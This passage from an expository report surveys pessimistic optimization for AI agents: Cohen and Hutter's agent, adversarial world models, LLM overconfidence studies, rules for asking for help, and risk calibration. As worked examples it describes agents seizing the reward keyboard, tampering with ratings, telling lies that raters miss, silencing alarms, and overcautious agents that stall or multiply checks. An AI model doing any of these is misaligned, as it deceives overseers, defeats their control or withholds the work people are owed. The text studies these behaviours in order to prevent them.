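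In the doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, which also covers the pessimistic imitator, Cohen (2023) says that both agents need more efficient ways to estimate uncertainty. Cohen develops a faster method for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models. This may help with the estimates, but it falls far short of providing a set of models that includes the real world.

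### Doubt about where the reward comes from

Because Cohen and Hutter's world models predict reward, the agent can be unsure what its reward depends on. In his 2020 post, Cohen imagines an agent whose operators in Oxford type its rewards on a keyboard. One hypothesis is that reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. Another is that it depends on which keys someone presses. While the operators type honestly, both fit the data. They disagree about what happens if the agent takes over the keyboard, as in this table with invented values:

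| Plan | Reward tracks satisfaction | Reward tracks the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Help the operators | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Seize the keyboard | 0.1 | 1 |

If the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis a probability of 80%, seizing the keyboard has an expected reward of 0.82, so an expected-value agent does it. Even an agent that thinks the satisfaction hypothesis is more likely may want to try tampering once to find out which hypothesis is true. But an agent with β = 0.8 or more keeps both hypotheses. It values seizing the keyboard at 0.1 and helping at 0.7, so it helps.

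Robust planning with a fixed reward doesn't provide this protection. If the designers define the reward as the number that arrives from the keyboard, a high number is good under every model in the set. The agent is pessimistic only about whether its attempt to take the keyboard would succeed, so a more reliable takeover is more attractive to it. The penalty in offline reinforcement learning falls in between, because it covers errors in predicting the recorded reward but not the possibility that the recorded number differs from what people meant.

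In the disk-space example, pessimism about the world alone didn't stop the agent from raising the alarm threshold. Cohen and Hutter's agent could consider two hypotheses, that the reward depends on the alarm and that it depends on free space. If past alarms went silent only when someone freed space, both hypotheses fit the data, so the pessimistic value of raising the threshold is low.

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument is informal. They would rather take seriously its worrying half, that an agent may come to believe the keyboard hypothesis, and demand more rigour from its reassuring half. Cohen expects that a β much lower than the safety theorem requires would prevent a takeover. That depends on how probable the satisfaction hypothesis is. If its probability were one in a million, β would have to exceed 99.9999% to guarantee that the agent kept the hypothesis.

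### An adversary that has to fit the data

Michael Cohen proposes a version for ordinary machine learning in *Safety cases for Pessimism*. Instead of listing world models, developers train one to predict the observations and rewards in the data while giving the agent as little reward as possible. Cohen calls this model the adversary. It solves

minimize the agent's expected reward in world model m, subject to loss(m) ≤ lowest loss + slack

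The loss measures how badly a model predicts the data and can include a penalty for complexity. The slack plays the role of β, so a larger slack makes the agent more pessimistic. The developers then train the agent inside the adversary's world, where the agent can try new actions, including ones no person has ever seen, and experience the consequences the adversary assigns to them.

Cohen applies this first to lying. Suppose every lie in the data earned the lowest reward. The data then fit both a model in which all lies are punished and one in which only the lies people notice are punished. The second may be the most probable model, but the adversary can choose the first, which is harsher, as long as its loss is within the slack. The agent then tries subtle lies during training and finds that they earn no reward.

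The weak point is Cohen's claim, made without an experiment, that developers can easily provide such data. Developers can write known lies and punish them, but the adversary also has to fit the data that the agent collects while acting in the world. Suppose this data includes 50 lies that the raters missed and rewarded. A model in which lies get no reward, except for a 1% chance of a recording error, gives each of these rewards a probability of 1%. Each one adds ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, to the model's loss, for a total of about 230. If the loss also measures complexity in nats, allowing 230 nats of extra loss would also let the adversary choose any model that is as accurate as the best one and has a description up to about 330 bits longer. Many of these models would predict disaster from harmless actions.

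With less slack, the adversary could choose a model in which every lie is punished except the kinds that were rewarded in the data. The agent would then avoid new kinds of lie but keep telling the old ones. Thumbs-ups for stolen restaurant tables would cause the same problem. An agent that was truthful from the start would add no rewarded lies to the data, but the initial data would also have to be free of them.

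The argument works better for tampering with feedback. Suppose an agent has tried to change its own ratings several times, and the developers caught and punished every attempt. This record fits both a world where all tampering is punished and one where successful tampering is rewarded, so the adversary chooses the first. Developers have a reasonable chance of preventing every successful act of tampering before training, whereas raters may miss lies every day. Developers could also let an agent succeed in a sealed test environment, then replace the reward it gave itself with zero. The adversary would then have to choose a world that fits these examples of punished success. Once a real success goes unnoticed and enters the data with a high reward, however, tampering has the same problem as the missed lies.

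Cohen extends the idea to a problem posed by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, in which developers want a "reporter" to tell them what an AI system knows. In their example, cameras watch a diamond, and a thief may fool them. A reporter trained on human labels might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or only whether a person watching the video would *think* it is. Cohen suggests training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. This works if at least one has learned to report the truth, but if all of them have learned to imitate the human viewer, none will report a theft that the cameras miss.

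An adversary with too much slack can predict a bad outcome for everything the agent might do, and the agent then stops acting. More examples of harmless actions would reduce this problem, as would limiting the pessimism to particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie. Cohen describes doing too little as a graceful failure. That is fair for an assistant that can wait for instructions, but an agent that stops acting while driving on a motorway could cause a crash.

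## Pessimism about the agent's own competence

A chess player who knows the rules and knows that the aim is checkmate has a correct world model and a correct reward, but can still lose. The player can work out from the rules where any one line of play leads, but there are far too many lines to examine them all.

An AI agent with a correct reward and a correct world model can still fail. Its search may miss a flaw in a plan, and the optimizer's curse makes this more likely for the plan it ranks highest. It may also make a mistake while carrying out a plan that would have worked. Its reported confidence may not reliably indicate either problem. Even an agent whose world model includes itself could predict these failures only by simulating its own reasoning, which takes at least as much work as doing the reasoning.

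Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, measured execution, review and confidence separately. They tested GLM-5.2, a large language model, and two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model was given 100 tasks to complete by typing commands in a terminal, and estimated its chance of success before starting each one. Each model also reviewed the same 32 attempts at each task, all made by Qwen3.5-9B, and picked the one it judged most likely to have succeeded.

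| Model | Solves the task in one attempt | Picks a successful attempt | Overestimates its success rate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.6% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 55.4% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 54.2% | 38 points |

Picking at random would have found a successful attempt 42% of the time, and perfect review would have found one 85% of the time.

A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. On one task from a harder set, Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 18% chance of success and solved the task once in 32 attempts, so its forecast was suitably low. But when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

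### When to act and when to ask

Suppose success gains 10 points, failure loses 50, and asking a person is worth 1. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting is worth

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

This is more than 1 only if p is above 51/60, or 0.85. In general, if success gains G, failure loses L and asking is worth A, the agent should act when p > (A + L)/(G + L). Raising the loss from 50 to 500 raises the threshold to about 0.98.

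Suppose the agent has succeeded in 18 of 20 practice runs. The point estimate of p is 0.90, which makes acting worth 4, so the agent should act. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the success rate at which 18 or more successes would happen only 5% of the time. It is about 0.72, which makes acting worth about −7, so a pessimistic agent asks.

Neither answer is obviously wrong. Asking earns 3 points less per task than acting if the true success rate is 0.90, but about 8 points more if it is 0.72. An agent that began by treating every success rate as equally likely would now expect to succeed 19/22 of the time, or 86%, and would narrowly prefer to act. More practice would settle the question, because with 180 successes in 200 runs the lower bound is about 0.86 and the pessimistic agent acts too.

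The lower bound protects against a lucky sample but not an unrepresentative one. If all 20 practice runs used small databases, the bound is weak evidence of how well the agent will handle a large one.

An agent often has no record of similar runs and relies on its own estimate of p. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies this case. A junior model keeps updating its belief about whether it will succeed, and defers to a stronger model when deferring has the higher expected value. The paper proves a bound on how much this rule can lose, but the bound depends on the belief being well calibrated, and the rule failed in simulations where the belief was not.

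### How well language models predict their own success

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Calibration alone isn't enough to decide when to ask. An agent that solves a third of its tasks and always predicts one third is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions can't be used to tell which tasks it will fail. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for an agent that guesses.

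Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the study of self-prediction from recalling facts to completing long tasks. On 100 software problems from SWE-bench Pro, one copy of a model wrote a patch, and other copies estimated the chance of success before the work started, while it was under way, and after seeing the finished patch.

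| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the patch didn't help any of the models tell successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse, although none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and identified the main risk. The reviewer of the finished patch raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

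Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when it was a quarter of the way through a task to 17% when it was three quarters through, but it fell by similar amounts on the tasks the model solved and the ones it failed. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would have done so about as often when it was on course to succeed as when it was on course to fail.

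These errors matter a lot for the act-or-ask rule. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success, made before starting each task, averaged 99%. With the payoffs above, it would have acted on nearly every task and lost an average of about 37 points per task.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether the fault lies in the estimates or in the decisions based on them. Models from 2024 and 2025 were offered a series of nine contracts for small programming jobs. A completed job earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, and each model could complete about half of the jobs. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so a better decision rule would not have helped these models much.

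### Whether experience and training help

After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see all the earlier results. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more selective without getting better at telling which jobs it could do. Its estimates already contained enough information for this selectivity to raise profits. Every model Barkan and colleagues tested still expected to succeed more than half the time after failing half the time.

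Working through a single long task helped even less. On problems from SWE-bench Verified, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at the end than at the start at predicting which problems they would solve.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the average gap between stated and actual success rates, grouped by confidence level, fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

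For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug hunt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally. Rescaling the original estimates to match the model's record would have calibrated them better, without a bug hunt. For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad patches. This suggests that the reviewers found real flaws, but with only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance. A worst-case rule that took the lower of the model's own estimates from before and after the work also improved calibration, but less than the bug hunt did.

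*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) goes further by training on outcomes. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stated its confidence c at every step of a task. When the task ended, each step earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This reward is one minus the Brier score. If the true chance of success is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70.

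In simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could often tell from the first step. It still had difficulty telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task, so its confidence is good enough for deciding whether to start a task, but not for deciding whether to stop halfway. Some of the results from recorded tasks also need care, because in two of three environments the step number and the length of the output predicted the outcome at least as well as the trained confidence did.

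### Asking for help when errors are irreversible

None of this covers how an agent can learn when a single mistake could be irreversible. For example, an agent can't safely run a command to find out whether the command deletes the only backup, so it has to ask someone who already knows.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent has a mentor. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's. It never observes the probabilities, so it learns only by asking.

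Even if an agent can transfer advice between similar situations, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if it asks for help in only a vanishing fraction of steps. Transfer here means that if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, its risk in another exceeds that of the right action there by at most L times the distance between the two. The proof divides the range of situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that the agent learns nothing about the others by asking in one. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, and L = 1. The agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. It makes about half a million wrong guesses, each adding an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about four in a million, while the mentor's is 100%.

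The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning that its VC or Littlestone dimension is finite. The VC version also requires situations to arrive with some randomness. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights by occasionally asking the mentor what to do, at random times, which keeps its mistakes rare. It also asks before taking any action it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation, which keeps each mistake small.

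If n numbers describe a situation, then over T steps the agent's shortfall from the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions it asks grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The shortfall and the number of questions per step therefore both go to zero as T grows, but questions per step fall very slowly when situations are complex (large n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million steps if n = 1 and about 720,000 if n = 10.

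A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's actions now change which situations it meets later, possibly permanently, and nobody resets the environment. Its average reward still approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. Both papers' guarantees require the agent to measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that building a perfect detector for this is an unsolved problem.

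In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) instead gives the agent a list of N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, meaning a state that permanently reduces what the agent can achieve, and must take the best action with at least some small probability ε. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

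This agent can outperform its advisor, because the advisor only has to find the best action occasionally. With a planning horizon of H steps, the average loss compared with the best policy shrinks as H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows only as H^(1/4). The theorems for Cohen and Hutter's mentor rule don't give rates. But the bound on the loss also contains a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses that factor is 1,000, so even ignoring the other constants, the horizon has to exceed a trillion steps before the bound guarantees anything.

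### What questions cost

The act-or-ask rule treats the value of asking as fixed, but it depends on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent lacks some information, which it can ask for or look for in old records. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the information, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. The chance that the next search succeeds starts at 25% and falls to 17%, 10% and 6% after successive failures, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

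An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early. If it has three hours of other work and the person takes two hours to reply, asking at the start lets it work while it waits, which saves the two hours it would lose by asking at the end. But its question may delay a more urgent one from another agent. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that treats each task separately is optimal. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and its average cost was 18–31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

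Too many questions also make the answers worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In a company study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of the testers' own files were at stake, and Anthropic used the study to argue for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants required to review an agent's actions as it worked approved 40% of those that went beyond what it was supposed to do.

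Asking for help is worth less when the helper is inattentive. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of success, success gains 10 points, failure loses 50, and asking means showing a person the plan. If the person stops every bad plan and no good ones, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, less the person's time. If the person stops only 13.6% of bad plans, asking is worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 50, or about −0.6 points, so the agent would do better to drop the task.

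How an agent asks for approval also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that permission prompts usually show a command rather than its effects. Someone who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script has approved whatever the script contains. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan at least gives them something to judge.

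### Recognizing the need for help

An agent can also fail to notice that it has anything to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave agents a tool for asking about them. On the database tasks, four leading models solved 86–91% with full information but only 5–39% when they had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the removed or obscured details. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

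The missing details are mostly about what the user wants, but noticing that they are missing takes competence. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% from the task description alone, so it had to start the work before it could identify most of the gaps it found. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It then solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

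A model that recognizes when it should ask may still not ask. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, had ten models judge whether an agent should take a proposed action, then gave them the same tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Part of the gap may arise because the models could choose a different action from the one they had judged. Some models also responded poorly to the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human annotators more often than any other model, but its rate of acting was the same within each of the 12 pairs of scenarios that differed in how serious a mistake would be.

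Developers can judge an agent's competence by its record instead of relying on its insight into itself. If the payoffs are those of the act-or-ask rule, the agent in the earlier example, which completed 35 of 50 test migrations, should ask before the next one, however confident it is. But someone still has to decide which past migrations resemble the next one, and if the agent decides, the result again depends on its own competence.

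## Setting the amount of pessimism and combining several kinds

A developer who has chosen a conservative method still has to choose a number that sets how cautious the agent is. An agent with too little caution can exploit errors, while one with too much asks for help or does nothing when it should act.

### What each number controls

| Method | Setting | More cautious when | What the number measures |
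|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound | λ | larger | Points deducted per unit of uncertainty |
| Entropic formula for reward models | β | smaller | The imagined adversary's cost for changing the probabilities |
| KL penalty | β | larger | Points deducted per nat of departure from the base policy |
| Worst case over world models | β | closer to 1 | Share of the agent's belief that the kept models cover |
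| Quantilizer | q | larger | Fraction of the base policy's actions it keeps |
| Impact penalty | λ | larger | Points deducted per unit of change |

Lowering β makes an agent more cautious under the entropic formula but less cautious under a KL penalty. A developer who uses a single β for both, as Hahami and colleagues do, therefore can't increase both kinds of caution at once.

There is no fixed conversion between the settings of different pessimism methods. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the entropic formula deducts σ²/(2β) from their mean. With β = 0.3, this is about the same as using a 95% lower bound if σ = 1, an 80% bound if σ = 0.5, and a 99.96% bound if σ = 2.

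The safety bound for Cohen and Hutter's agent depends on the event and on the probability the agent initially gave the true world model, as well as on β, so β = 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance of safety. Their informal reading is that such an agent should act on any pattern it is more than 99% sure is real. They suspect that people very often overlook patterns this well supported, so the agent could still outperform a human mentor.

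Developers usually know how much risk they will accept, but not which penalty weight achieves it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the acceptable risk and works out how far an agent may depart from a safe policy. It limits the ratio of the agent's probability of taking any action to the safe policy's probability of taking it, like a quantilizer's 1/q. The method estimates the risk at each limit by reweighting records of the safe policy, so developers don't have to deploy the new policy to measure its risk.

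Picking the loosest limit that looks safe would bring back the optimizer's curse, since it favours limits whose risk the data happen to understate. The method therefore starts with strict limits and loosens them only while every limit tried so far passes with an added safety margin. The guarantee covers the average loss and assumes the environment stays the same. In a test on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control improved the results because the agent wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

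### Adding up several worst cases

Suppose each of the four uncertainties adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 to a plan's estimated value. A 95% lower bound for one error deducts 1.645, so applying a separate bound for each of the four deducts about 6.6 in total. But the variances of independent errors add, so the total error has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and a single 95% lower bound on the total deducts only about 3.3.

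The true value falls more than 6.6 below the estimate about once in 2,000 cases, so a developer who wanted 95% confidence gets 99.95%. The extra pessimism can change the agent's decision. If the plan's estimated value is 5 and asking a person is worth 1, the agent acts under the joint bound, where the plan is worth 1.7, but asks under the four separate bounds, where it is worth −1.6.

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the same effect when a risk is the product of several independent factors. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), an article on US health regulation, gives the example of an analyst who doubles each of five independent factors and so overstates the expected risk by a factor of 32.

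Penalties based on variance avoid this problem when errors are independent, because the four separate penalties add up to the penalty on the total. When errors are positively correlated, the sum of the separate penalties is too small.

If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 4 + 12ρ. The 95% deduction rises from 3.3 at ρ = 0 to 5.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 6.6 at ρ = 1. High correlations are plausible when one language model scores the plan, guesses what the user wants, predicts the consequences and estimates its own chance of success. An unfamiliar kind of database, for example, could make it overconfident about all four. Developers can estimate the correlation if they have logged the four errors separately on past tasks. Without such records, the larger deduction is safer for an agent that relies on one model for all four jobs.

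The agent also needs to deduct more when it searches through many plans. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good plans with independent errors, the chosen plan's total error averages about 5.0, so deducting 3.3 is not enough. For the bound to hold for the chosen plan 95% of the time, the agent has to deduct about 6.6, which happens to match the sum of the four separate bounds.

For plans with many steps, a developer can limit how many things the agent assumes will go wrong at once. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) lets the planner assume that at most D states behave differently from its best estimate. Setting D = 0 ignores the uncertainty, and setting D to the number of states gives the usual approach of assuming the worst case for each state separately. The disk-space table is similar, since only one thing is unsound in each column.

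If states deviate independently, D can be quite small. For example, if each of 100 states has a 2% chance of deviating, the formula from Mannor and colleagues implies that at most 6 deviate, with at least 95% probability, so the planner can ignore the case where all 100 do. But a limit of 6 would be far too low if the deviations were not independent, such as when a single software update changes 50 states at once. Finding the best plan is computationally hard in general if the deviations are fixed in advance, but much easier if the agent observes each deviation as it happens, because the planner can keep count of how many are left.

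### Calibrating the strength from experience

The right strength depends on which situations the agent meets and how well its penalty tracks harm, so developers often can't work it out in advance. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust it while the agent works. After each step, the agent receives a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the rule updates the strength:

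new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the acceptable average loss and η sets the size of the adjustments. Overman and Bayati use this version, where a larger λ means more caution. Lekeufack and colleagues mostly use the opposite sign. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe steps to reverse the increase from one loss.

The guarantee requires that enough caution is safe. In the simplest case, there is some level λ_safe at or above which the agent incurs no loss. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ_safe + η, then after n steps

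average loss ≤ α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

This follows from adding up the updates. Over n steps, λ changes by η times the difference between the total loss and αn. Losses stop once λ reaches λ_safe, so λ can never rise above λ_safe + η. The total loss can therefore exceed αn by at most (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1. With λ_safe = 1, λ₀ = 0 and the values of α and η above, the average loss is at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000.

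The proof makes no assumption about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. The full theorem also covers cases where caution takes a few steps to work, since even a careful robot may need time to change course. But if the cautious option is harmful, like doing nothing on a motorway, each loss raises λ and pushes the agent further towards that option.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people. The robot crossed faster than with an earlier calibration method, but it collided with people when η was too low to make it cautious in time. The rule responds only to uncertainty that affects decisions, since a bad prediction about a pedestrian far from the robot's path causes no loss.

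Overman and Bayati applied the rule to their penalty for departing from a baseline action. They tested it on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures for studying whether agents behave ethically. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
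| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. The small excess at the 5% target is well within what the bound allows after only 100 steps. At the 15% target, the agent gave up about a fifth of its reward in the second game but none in the first.

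Overman and Bayati prove that short delays in the measured loss do little harm and that random errors in it average out, but a consistent error does not. If users give a thumbs-up for every stolen restaurant table, the rule counts each theft as a safe step and lowers λ.

### Why a low average does not prevent a catastrophe

Deleting a company's only backup once in 10,000 steps adds just 0.0001 to an agent's average loss. The rule raises λ only after the backup is gone.

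Starting with more caution helps only temporarily. If λ starts at λ_safe + η, the bound rules out a loss of 1 for just under 1/α steps, but only because λ stays high enough in that time to keep the agent at its safe option. Once λ falls below λ_safe, the bound allows a first catastrophe.

Long safe periods also make the agent less careful. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, 1,000 safe steps lower λ by 5. If the environment then becomes dangerous, the agent could incur 53 losses before λ returns to its starting value, and its average loss would still be about 5%. In another experiment, Overman and Bayati stop λ from falling below zero, which limits this problem without weakening the bound. But the agent may need 11 losses in a row to get from λ = 0 to a safe level of 1.

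Lekeufack and colleagues also describe how to set the strength before deployment, using n past decisions for which developers can work out the loss at each strength. To keep the expected loss below ε, the average loss on those decisions has to be at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. Even if none of the decisions causes a loss, developers need at least 99 of them for a 1% limit and 999,999 for a limit of one in a million. Few developers will have that many relevant records for a rare catastrophe.

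Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions. For example, developers could block any command that deletes the last copy of a file, regardless of the agent's recent record.

### Pessimism about chosen questions

In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Michael Cohen suggests making an agent pessimistic about certain questions and risk-neutral about the rest. For example, developers with a dataset of truths and lies could make the agent pessimistic about whether it is lying, but leave it risk-neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays.

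This would avoid much of the penalty from adding up worst cases. In the example with four errors, the agent deducts 1.6 instead of 6.6 if it is pessimistic about only one of them. The agent also wouldn't refuse a harmless action because of a far-fetched hypothesis that the data can't rule out.

But the developers have to choose the questions and provide examples for each. Cohen and Hutter designed their agent to avoid catastrophes that nobody knows how to specify, and selective pessimism gives up that protection. For example, an agent that is pessimistic only about whether it is lying would not be pessimistic about deleting the only backup, or about making a true statement that leaves out an important fact, if the developers labelled such statements as truths. It would judge these actions by their expected value, and a search through many plans would tend to find the ones whose unlisted dangers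 it underestimates.

Uneven pessimism can also distort the agent's priorities. Suppose an agent has time to prevent only one of two harms. The first is on the list and has an expected severity of 10, while the second is not on the list and has an expected severity of 100. If pessimism multiplies the severity of the listed harm by 32, the agent treats it as 320 and prevents the smaller harm.

Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that this happened in US regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency gave high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant because its early emission estimates were about five times its final ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser want to keep estimates of risk separate from decisions about what to do. For an AI agent, this would mean treating lies as very bad without exaggerating how likely they are. That works well if the agent's probabilities are reliable, but doubt about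 them is the main reason to be pessimistic.

Cohen also suggests using less pessimism overall while making harmful hypotheses more complex, so that the agent can disregard them. This approach doesn't need a list of questions, but it protects only against dangers simple enough for the agent to still consider. Developers could instead combine selective pessimism with a limit on how far the agent may depart from trusted behaviour, which would cover some of the dangers they forgot to list.

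### Whether excessive pessimism fails gracefully

Cohen's claim that too much pessimism fails gracefully is most convincing when the agent has a mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually matches its mentor for any β below 1, so too much pessimism mainly takes up more of the mentor's time, possibly a lot more.

The evidence is less reassuring when the agent has no mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett that found planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Nichols and Zeckhauser call it an open question whether conservative risk estimates raise or lower overall risk, because such estimates divert attention from larger dangers.

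Even a very pessimistic agent may act rather than do nothing. In the disk-space example, the agent that was pessimistic about everything asked for help because asking was worth 1 in every column. Suppose instead that its question might reveal confidential file names to the wrong person, so that asking has a worst case of −6. The worst case is −5 for raising the alarm threshold and −20 for every remaining option. The most pessimistic agent would now raise the threshold, which silences the alarm without freeing any space.

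Developers can check for this by simulating the agent at maximum pessimism and seeing which option it chooses. If it asks someone who has time to answer, too much pessimism will probably do little harm. If it silences the alarm, developers need to give it a safer fallback before making it more pessimistic.

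## What goes wrong when pessimism is aimed at the wrong uncertainty

A pessimistic agent lowers the scores of options it is unsure about. An option keeps its score if its flaws lie in something the agent trusts, so it looks better by comparison. Pessimism about the wrong uncertainty can therefore do more harm than no pessimism.

The table lists what each method leaves unprotected and how an evaluator might notice the resulting failure.

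| Method | Guards against | Takes on trust | Typical failure when that trust is misplaced | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence bound on a reward model | Badly predicted human judgements | The judgements themselves | Gives popular but mistaken answers | Reward models agree with each other but not with experts |
| Worst case over utility functions | Serving one possible wish at another's expense | The world model | Does something harmless-looking that breaks something else | People with different wishes all object |
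| Impact penalty | Unstated wishes that things stay as they are | The task reward, the baseline and the predicted effects | Games the task in a way that changes little | High reward and low measured impact, but the task isn't done |
| Quantilizer | Proxy errors on actions people rarely take | The base policy | Repeats bad habits that people already have | A harmful habit is more common than in human records |
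| KL penalty | Large departures from the base policy | The base policy, and the absence of extreme reward errors | Makes one cheap departure with lasting effects | Low divergence per token, but whole episodes unlike human ones |
| Worst case over world models, with a fixed reward | Wrong predictions about consequences | The reward | Protects its source of reward from people | It predicts higher rewards than people ever give |
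| Lower bound on the agent's success rate | Failing to carry out a plan | The goal | Pursues the wrong goal very carefully | Checks and permissions multiply, but users are no better off |

### When caution favours taking control

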